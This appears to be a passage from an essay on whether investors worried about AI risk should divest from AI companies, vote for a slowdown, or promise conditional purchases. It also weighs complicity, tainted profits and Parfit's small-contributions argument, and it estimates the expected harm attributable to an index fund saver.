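Investors must care much more about others to sell their shares than to vote for a change. If every company faced DuPont's choice, nobody in the model would divest unless some investors valued a dollar for someone else at about 4 cents or more of their own money. Each investor who sells bears a cost alone, and other investors buy most of the shares sold. A successful vote spreads the cost over all shareholders, including those who voted against it.

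Suppose Alphabet's shareholders voted on whether to slow its AI research, which would cost the company $100 billion, or about 2.3% of its value. Someone with $10,000 in an index fund has perhaps $600 in Alphabet and would lose about $14 if the vote passed. If they thought the slowdown would prevent more than $100 billion of harm, they would have a strong reason to vote for it.

But the model assumes that everyone knows how large the harm is, and investors don't agree on whether faster AI research is harmful. A majority for slowing it down is very unlikely at the moment. In the model, when most investors don't care about a harm, voting achieves nothing and selling is at least as good. Broccardo and colleagues add that selling may suit a small, committed group because it attracts more attention. A vote makes the news at most twice, when a company announces it and when it counts the votes, while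 a divestment campaign can make the news each time a famous investor joins.

Voting has become more effective on some issues. In the 2021 season, 20% of environmental and social proposals won a majority, up from 3% in 2016. But Edmans and colleagues note that BlackRock, the largest asset manager, began to oppose many climate proposals because it didn't think they served its clients' financial interests.

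The founders of Meta and Alphabet control those companies, so no proposal can pass there against their wishes. If slowing down costs a company $100 billion, a founder who owns 10% of it loses $10 billion. Like the Bronfmans, the founders would need to care much more about other people than a diversified saver does to support slowing down. Voting is therefore more promising at Amazon and Microsoft, and selling has the least effect at Microsoft.

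Edmans and colleagues describe a third option, in which a large investor promises to buy a harmful company's shares if it reforms. This gives managers a reason to change, whereas refusing to buy under any circumstances only makes it harder for the company to raise money. The promise works best when the reform removes much of the harm and investors can see whether it has happened. Complete exclusion is better for companies such as makers of controversial weapons, where no reform would help much.

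For AI, the better choice depends on what the investor fears. If they fear careless development, they could promise to buy shares in companies that give outside evaluators full access to their models. If they fear the speed of research itself, only a slowdown would satisfy them, and a company is unlikely to accept that for a slightly higher share price. The promise also has less influence at a company whose founder can't be outvoted.

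An investor who cares only about reducing harm may be unable to make a believable promise to buy a company's shares if it reforms. Once the company has reformed, buying its shares would help it grow and do more of whatever harm remains, so the investor would rather break the promise. In the model, an investor who also wants to make money is more believable, because buying the shares is profitable. This applies only to large funds.

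Index fund managers usually cast shareholder votes on behalf of the fund's owners. But some managers, including BlackRock, have started to let clients decide how to vote, and others publish their voting policies. A saver who moves to a fund with a better voting policy gives that policy more votes, even if the move doesn't affect share prices.

### Complicity, profits and small contributions

Some people would refuse to own AI shares even if they were certain that selling changed nothing. This kind of refusal is much older than divesting to influence companies. According to PRI, a United Nations-backed network of investors, people had long avoided businesses that conflicted with their beliefs, but the campaign against apartheid in the 1970s and 1980s was the first divestment campaign that tried to change events in the wider world. Broccardo and colleagues trace responsible investing back to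 1758, when Quakers in Philadelphia required their members to stop owning slaves. The Quakers did this because they thought owning people was wrong, without calculating whether it would reduce the total number of slaves.

Whether this reasoning applies to AI depends on what a saver objects to. Broccardo and colleagues point out that most people who worry about carbon dioxide don't morally object to every company that emits it, but would like companies to emit less. Someone who thinks AI research is moving somewhat too fast is in a similar position. Someone who thinks it is wrong at any speed to build a technology that might kill everyone has a better reason to want no part in it.

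**Complicity.** A company's managers work on behalf of its shareholders, who own it. This makes a shareholder complicit in a way that someone who merely benefits from AI isn't. Complicity seems greatest for an investor who buys Alphabet because of its AI research and has a say in what it does. An index fund owner didn't choose Alphabet for its research, and the fund's manager votes for them. Their $600 stake is about one seven-billionth of Alphabet, and they can't sell it without leaving the fund. Their complicity is therefore slight, but it is harder to excuse if they know what they own and a similar fund without AI companies costs no more.

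**Profiting from wrongdoing.** Roth Tran lists avoiding "tainted profits" among the reasons for divestment. Selling is an odd response to this worry, because a saver who sells Alphabet after its price has risen keeps the profit. Giving the profit away would be a better response. If a $10,000 index fund holds $2,500 in AI companies and those shares gain 10% in a year, the owner could donate the $250 gain and keep the fund. That wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to owning the shares at all.

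**Many small contributions.** In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each increase every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony, but each can say that nobody would feel the difference if he alone stopped. An index fund owner might make the same excuse for speeding up AI research by a fraction of a millisecond.

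If 100 million people each have $10,000 in index funds and their effects add up, together they move AI research ahead by about 4.4 hours in a year. On the 1-point view of the risk, that is about 40,000 expected deaths, or 0.0004 per person. Having an effect too small to notice doesn't excuse anyone, because the 40,000 deaths are the sum of such effects.

But the estimate for a single saver already includes this harm, because it uses the saver's expected effect, even if that effect is too small to see, instead of rounding it down to zero. Adding the total harm as a separate reason would count it twice. An index fund owner who accepts the 1-point view is responsible for about 0.0004 expected deaths. A donation of about $2 to a good health charity would prevent about as many.
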